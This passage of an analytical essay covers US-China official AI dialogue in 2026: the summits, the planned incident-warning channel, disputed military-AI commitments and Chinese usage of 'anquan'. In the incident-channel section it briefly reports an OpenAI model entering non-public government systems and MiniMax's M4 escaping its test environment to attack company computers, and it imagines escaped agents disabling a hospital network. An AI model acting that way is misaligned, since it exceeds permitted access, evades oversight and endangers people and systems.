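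The two governments then held no official AI dialogue until September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. Most of the superiority rhetoric came in those months, but so did a change of US president, a tariff war and new chip controls. Any of these could have delayed the talks.

### How the talks resumed

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo described China and the United States as "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together on governing the technology. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, American and other specialists were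 less sure what the new channels would achieve.

In July, Reuters reported that the US and China would hold talks on AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September. They would be the first such talks under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators interpreted the American interest as a sign of weakness. In their view, Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month.

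Anthropic had argued in May that talks go best when the United States has a large lead. Commentators on both sides attribute negotiations to their own country's strength. If Chinese officials also believe this, American boasting would not necessarily deter them from negotiating, but it would give them a reason to strengthen their position first, as CICIR's analysts recommend.

The first round took place on the weekend before the summit, as part of the trade negotiations led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). On 24 September the Commerce Ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

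That arrangement helps to explain why the month's hostile statements did so little damage. The Commerce Ministry was responsible for both the trade talks and the angry reply of 9 September on distillation, which also offered AI talks. Within a fortnight, its officials were evidently able to condemn American policy and negotiate with the people who made it. The *Global Times* attacks on Amodei ended only three or four days before the round began.

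Handling AI through trade talks also has drawbacks. Trade negotiators exchange concessions, so one country could withhold a safety measure that both need until it gets chips or tariff cuts. It also puts economic officials in charge, and they may know little about how laboratories test a model.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi's state visit ended on Friday 25 September. The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late that night, and the Chinese government published its own text on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times story, quotes both. The two texts match almost sentence for sentence, except that they use different names for the technology.

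| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | risks and benefits related to SI | risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | a bilateral channel for SI incidents | a bilateral channel for AI incidents |

Trump now calls AI in general "super intelligence" because he dislikes the word "artificial". The American title therefore does not show that the two governments agreed to discuss the kind of superintelligence that Aschenbrenner and Amodei forecast.

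*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's public language does not support this claim. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "artificial intelligence". Xinhua did print "super intelligence" in November, but only when reporting what Trump had said; in the same article, Xi spoke of AI. Beijing may have agreed to let the Americans use their own term, and the White House may have presented that as a shared decision.

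The presidents also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. The Associated Press found no major breakthrough and called the one-page Chinese statement light on details (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the agency that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

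Two days later a reporter said that Beijing had always wanted the UN to lead on AI governance, and asked Guo whether a two-country mechanism, which was closer to the American model, marked a change. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), Guo did not answer directly. He repeated that the UN should be the main channel and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States. The question was fair, because Xi had said in Shanghai that AI should not be a solo performance by one country, and two months later he was arranging a mechanism for only two. Beijing can reply that a channel for accidents between the two leading AI powers makes no rules for other countries.

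### What the incident channel lacks

Some have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reports that the governments have not said which incidents would require a warning, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

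Two recent incidents show why the reporting threshold matters. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. MiniMax's M4 escaped its test environment and attacked the company's own computers. Neither model is known to have harmed anyone in the other country, so a rule limited to such harm would leave both incidents out, and neither government would learn from the other's near misses. A broader rule would cover them but would also require each government to tell its rival what its best models can do.

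Suppose that AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and disabled a hospital network in China. Washington would use the channel to say that this was an accident. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe it, and they could recall Amodei's hope that democratic intelligence services would use AI against autocracies. Beijing agreed to the channel despite such language, but the language could make a warning sent through it less credible in a crisis. American officials would have similar doubts about a Chinese warning, since their agencies had just said that the Chinese government probably knew about a huge distillation campaign.

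### Shenzhen and the November round

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the next round. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report carried by ChinaTechNews. China's public summary of the dialogue had not listed those subjects. Bessent warned that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide", and the plan included no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out.

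Six days later, and three days before Trump and Xi were to meet at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. The new measures covered overseas datacentres where Chinese companies rent computing power, a gap in the earlier controls that Anthropic and Amodei had asked Washington to close. The United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. On 16 November a reporter asked whether that agreement would affect the summit. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, China News Service reported. She then said that the two sides were in contact about the meeting, which went ahead as planned.

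Xinhua's account of the 19 November meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence from Xi on AI. He said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against its security risks and make sure it "always remains under human control". At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

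The next day Bessent told CNBC about a more specific result. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention such an agreement, whereas both governments had published the commitment on nuclear weapons in Lima two years earlier. Until Beijing publishes this one too, the claim depends on the word of one American official who had reason to present the trip as a success.

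The arrangement's content is also uncertain. In the same interview, Bessent said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved, which is a much weaker rule. Ship defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile would break the first version but not the second. Even the first version might permit one Chinese operator to direct 200 drones, depending on what "involved" means. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

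It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting itself would "advance" the dialogue, so Washington may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Neither Xinhua's account nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of officials, an agreed test or a working incident channel. If specialists met, the governments have not made the results public. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

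### What the hostility may have cost

Superiority rhetoric alone did not stop Beijing from cooperating in September 2026. Amodei had just published a plan to widen the American lead, Bessent was warning of disaster if China won, and the *Global Times* was attacking both sides of the American debate, but Beijing still sent its negotiators. In November it went ahead even after the chip controls were tightened, which was a much more serious provocation than rhetoric.

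The two governments have so far tried only the least demanding kinds of cooperation. Talking about risk commits neither to anything, and a warning channel is useful even to bitter enemies. The rhetoric might matter much more if either side asked the other to give up a capability or admit inspectors. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings said cooperation might start with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust between the governments could hinder progress. Xiao Qian's point that Chinese officials usually want trust before they cooperate also suggests that distrust could be an obstacle.

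Washington has not tested Beijing's willingness to cooperate. Trump's remark about guardrails in September is unusually direct evidence of why the agreement set no limits, because he gave the American lead as his reason. Bessent made a related argument after Shenzhen, saying that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If the administration considers that lead a safety measure, it has little reason to propose limits that might shrink it.

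China deserves less credit than this contrast suggests. Xi urged coordination, but China has not publicly proposed a shared ceiling on capabilities, a list of forbidden experiments or mutual inspection. Guo prefers to work through the UN, where Beijing would have a veto if decisions required consensus, as the Initiative proposes. Trump's refusal also spares Beijing from saying whether it would accept limits itself.

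### Scientists and scholars

Experts outside government have been able to go further, and they continued to meet when the rhetoric grew harsher. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI and Anthropic had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023 to discuss AI risks. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing under the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private conferences. They proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, helping people to build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving its makers. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

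The series met again in Shanghai in July 2025, the week the White House published its plan for "global dominance". The signatories, again including Hinton and Yao, called on developers to show that they can keep advanced systems under human control. The Brookings and Tsinghua talks have also continued, and in October 2026 Brookings hosted a discussion of practical steps for the new official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

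These meetings are good evidence that well-informed people in both countries can describe the same dangers in the same words, but weaker evidence about governments. The participants already favoured cooperation when they accepted the invitation, and their red lines don't bind any laboratory. Beijing tolerates the meetings and may learn from them, but it would not have to disown any policy if they failed. China's own travel restrictions may now hinder the meetings more than American essays do, because laboratory staff who need official approval to go abroad can't easily join a private discussion of what their models do.

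### What does Beijing mean by AI safety?

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", and it appears in the name of the Ministry of State Security. An English speaker may use "safety" for preventing accidents and "security" for stopping enemies, but a Chinese official can leave open which he means. Translators have to choose, so foreigners may read a phrase such as "AI security risks" as a promise to control dangerous machines when the writer meant spies or dissidents.

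Sceptics can point to how Chinese regulators have used the word *anquan*. In early 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued basic *anquan* requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public. The requirements list 31 risks, and the first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as text that incites people to overthrow the state or harms national unity. Others concern discrimination, trade secrets and personal rights. A company has to test its model on a large bank of questions and show that it refuses those it should not answer. Passing such a test shows that a chatbot is politically reliable, but gives very little evidence about whether an AI agent would try to escape.

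Yet the committee also told companies to pay attention to longer-term risks, including AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It set no test for these risks, but the document already included both meanings. Detailed rules and enforcement have focused on the political meaning, with mostly general warnings about the other.

The same caution applies to three Chinese statements from autumn 2026. In one, the minister of state security called for faster work on preventing and managing AI risks. His ministry catches spies and protects the Party's rule, so the risks he meant almost certainly included threats to political security. His statement is therefore weak evidence of concern about uncontrolled AI.

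On 3 November the state planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The agency's job is to promote economic growth, so it has less reason than a security ministry to exaggerate the danger. But the State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and left it out of the plan for 2025. The promise to speed up legislation means little until a draft appears and shows which hazards the law would cover.

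The third statement is much harder to explain as a concern about political security. In November, *Qiushi* published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. Its author warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself ever faster, could even threaten human survival. Concern about forbidden content would not explain that warning, so *anquan* in this essay includes the danger that worries Hinton and Amodei.

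Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the warning in *Qiushi* the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. The Bletchley declaration, which the Chinese government signed in 2023, has more official weight than a journal article, but its language is much milder, mentioning "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. By printing the warning, *Qiushi* signals to officials that they may take the subject seriously, but this does not oblige any ministry to act.

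The essay also departs from Di Dongsheng and other scholars, who in 2025 had dismissed the American expectation of self-improving AI as a kind of faith. A year later, the Party's journal was treating such self-improvement as a possible danger to everyone. This could help the dialogue, since the two governments would be discussing the same hazard. It could also worsen the rivalry, because an official who believes that AI may soon improve itself without human help has new reason to fear both losing control of it and that the Americans will develop such AI first.

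Western governments have blurred the two meanings as well. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US plan of that July did not use the term "AI safety". Bessent's "safeguards" cover both models that escape and Chinese models that attack American networks. The choice of word matters less to the dialogue than whether officials will name a particular failure, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, and agree on how to test for it. The published descriptions of the talks so far include no such failure.
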